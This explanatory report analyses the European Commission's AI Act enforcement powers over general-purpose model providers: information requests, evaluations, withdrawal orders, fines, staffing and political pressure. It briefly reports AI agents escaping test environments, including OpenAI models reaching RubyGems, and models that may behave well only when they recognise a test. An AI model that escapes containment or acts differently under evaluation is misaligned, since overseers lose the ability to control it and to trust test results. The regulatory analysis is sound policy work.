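If the Commission opens formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, it can use four powers it has held since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, order the provider to change or withdraw it, and impose fines. The powers become more severe in that order, but the Commission does not always have to start with the mildest. For example, it can fine a company for a breach without first ordering the company to correct it.

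### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider's lawyers can send the answers, but the provider remains responsible if they are incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

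For a systemic-risk model, the Commission might ask for the chip logs behind a compute estimate, the raw results of a hacking test, or the messages in which staff decided to let an experiment continue. It can ask narrower questions of companies that have signed the Code, because they should already have given it their Frameworks and Model Reports.

### Evaluating a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so when the information it has gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

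The AI Office can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Recital 164, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows independent experts to carry out the evaluation on the Office's behalf.

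An API is enough to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but finding out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test may require access to its hidden reasoning or internal workings. Article 92 does not mention model weights, but the Commission could argue that the broad term "technical means" includes examining them at the company's premises.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' cooperation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The Commission can now fine a provider for refusing access.

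### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

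Although the Act calls these requests, they work as orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the four additional duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider kept poor records of serious incidents but its model showed no unusual danger in the AI Office's tests, it would be unclear whether the Commission could use the first kind of measure, and the conditions for the second would not be met. Withdrawing the model would probably be disproportionate. The Commission could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55, and the threat of a fine might be enough to make it improve its records.

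A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. For example, a provider might commit to keeping agents off the internet during cybersecurity tests until outside experts have checked the test environment.

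Withdrawal is the strongest measure, but it has practical limits. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off for everyone, but the provider of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit points out that providers can also say they have shut down a model and now use a different one. Pandit thinks it is more important to establish which powers can prevent future incidents, and suggests that regulators clarify what mitigation they could require, such as limits on internet access.

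Providers have a right to be heard before the Commission orders a measure. The Act applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to them. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond but allows an exception for urgent cases.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. To impose a fine, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

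| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for the smaller company in the table. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion.

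These are maximums, and the fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. A provider therefore cannot count on a smaller fine for hiding evidence than for the breach it would reveal.

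### What the Digital Omnibus changed

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Digital Omnibus did not affect the powers over model providers that took effect in August. Its changes to the AI Office's powers mainly concern AI systems.

In May 2026, before the EU adopted the law, Christoph described a proposal to give the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to 高, the public complaint tool that the Commission launched in August covers matters within the Office's exclusive competence, so the final law appears to have kept a role of this kind. Under such a rule, the Office would supervise a developer's model and the chatbot the developer builds on it, while a national authority would normally supervise a recruitment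 tool that another company built on the same model.

Agence Europe reported that a compromise text from the member states would give the AI Office's representatives access to companies' premises, documents, employees and data, with powers comparable to those in competition law. This was a negotiating text, and Articles 91 to 93 do not mention searches of a model provider's offices. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission does reserve the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations.

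The Commission has since drafted procedural rules for its new work on AI systems. They do not apply to proceedings against model providers, for which the rules are already final in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published in November 2026, the draft implements Articles 75c and 75d, which concern AI systems. The institute broadly supports the draft's limitation periods and its safeguards on access to the file, but wants better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

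### Signatories and companies outside the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is the most prominent developer to have refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has the same legal duties as the others. The European Commission says that providers that have not signed the Code should use the EU SEND platform to send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. For example, a company that used no external evaluators would have to explain why its internal testers were skilled and independent enough.

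Under the guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Christoph sees this as a possible incentive to sign, provided the Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently.

Signing also has a drawback, because it gives the Office a detailed list of commitments to check. Pandit recommends examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept theirs, including those to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for departing from the voluntary Code. It has to show that the company also breached the Act, though an unexplained departure would be useful evidence.

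### The first requests and what followed

According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first formal requests, on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law also uses this phrase. Under that law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission requests information by formal decision, the company must answer.

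Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer the Commission's formal requests, and that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request before it imposes a fine. Article 101 does not expressly require this second request, so ignoring the first would be risky.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she would not name them. She said others had not received requests because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

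The safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These correspond closely to the Code's measures on security, external evaluation and post-market monitoring. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Some news reports combined the two sets of requests. For example, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) has a headline about requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents, which could suggest that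 the Commission was questioning all of them about safety failures.

In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged in September that OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the Act required. The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about their incidents. It sent more questions in November and was assessing replies in early December. At that point, it was not publicly known to have fined a model provider, ordered a measure under Article 93 or begun an evaluation under Article 92.

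The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents took place before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August. EU law does not normally allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so any fine related to these incidents would probably have to be based on something that happened or continued after that date, such as a missing incident report or a risk assessment that was still inadequate.

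#### Can the Commission act on failures during testing?

Lawyers also dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. He says that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

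A Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the attack also affected customers in the EU.

This position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement to Soares in September that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of the large pre-training run. The two could both hold if the duties cover the whole lifecycle but the Commission chooses not to enforce them against ordinary testing, a policy it could change. If Scannell is right that the Act excludes testing, an escape would not necessarily bring the test within the law, however serious its effects.

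The official's test is also weak in practice because the Commission would step in after an agent had escaped its test environment, and the best time to check that environment is before an escape.

### Complaints and information from insiders

The AI Office does not have to rely only on what providers send it. In August the Commission opened three channels for other people to report problems, which 高 describes:

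- Any person or company can submit a complaint about a suspected breach in an area where the AI Office has exclusive competence.
- Firms that build on someone else's model can complain that its provider is not meeting its duties under Articles 53 to 55, for example on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity.
- People who work with AI providers can use a secure and confidential whistleblower tool to report possible breaches.

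The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for systemic risk, because the important evidence is often inside the company. Outsiders could not have known in June that OpenAI's on-call team had let a cybersecurity test continue after a warning. But many people with such knowledge work in California, where EU whistleblower law may do little to protect them from their employers.

Downstream firms are better placed to notice changes in a released model. If an update makes a model run commands it used to refuse, a company that tests every new version of its own product might detect this within hours. But the company might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

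A report through any of these channels could lead the AI Office to request information.

### Staffing and verification

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the whole AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The 36 and the 38 probably refer to the same group.

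The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees for enforcement. McNeil describes the expansion as already under way, but Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, one of the policy groups behind November's open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

If each evaluation took six people two months, 36 people could complete at most 36 evaluations a year, with no time left to read Model Reports or investigate incidents. Dozens of models are probably above the compute threshold, and the most capable ones may need several evaluations a year as their providers update them. The Office can bring in outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it will still have to concentrate on a few companies, as Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI recommends.

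Because it has so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. The provider estimates the compute, runs most of the tests, sets the risk tiers and decides which changes are material. The Commission can fine a provider for lying, but only if the Office detects the lie.

Spot checks could deter some false statements with fairly little effort. Suppose a provider reports that its model solves 12% of a set of hacking tasks. The AI Office picks 50 of them at random and the model solves 15, or 30%. If the true rate were 12%, a result at least that high would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The provider might have an innocent reason for the gap, such as using weaker tools, but it would then have to explain why it had not drawn out the model's full abilities.

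Compute is harder to check after the fact, because logs can be incomplete and a provider can label training as research. The Office could compare a provider's estimate with its cloud bills, electricity use and number of chips. This comparison would not reveal a small error, but it should show whether the provider had reported only half its real total.

### Too slow or too burdensome?

In July 2025, well before the Commission could impose fines, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, among them those for general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete. The Commission replied that there would be no pause or grace period. The Digital Omnibus later gave companies extra time to comply with the rules for high-risk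 systems, but not with those for general-purpose models.

The Commission calls its guidelines on the model rules pragmatic because companies that make only minor changes to a model do not take on a provider's duties. An official also told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. These points help smaller companies more than the developers of systemic-risk models, who have to do most of the expensive work.

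US pressure on the EU extends beyond the AI Act. According to Soares, when the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump said the EU was "robbing" US firms and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading model developers are American, so a large fine for one of them under the AI Act could provoke a similar reaction.

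Other critics think the Commission is doing too little. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's initial response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says information requests are a necessary first step but not enough by themselves. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines.

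The Commission answers that the law is already strong enough. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU points to the duty to assess and mitigate risks, backed by large fines and even bans. This answers critics who want new laws, but Benifei objects to how the Commission uses the existing law.

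Four months without a fine is not unusual for EU enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Touzet expects the first three to six months of AI Act enforcement to set the tone for years, so early formal steps would matter even if fines come much later. The Digital Services Act's pace would also be too slow for AI models. OpenAI has recently released a new version about every three months, so a model could be about eight versions out of date by the end of a two-year case.
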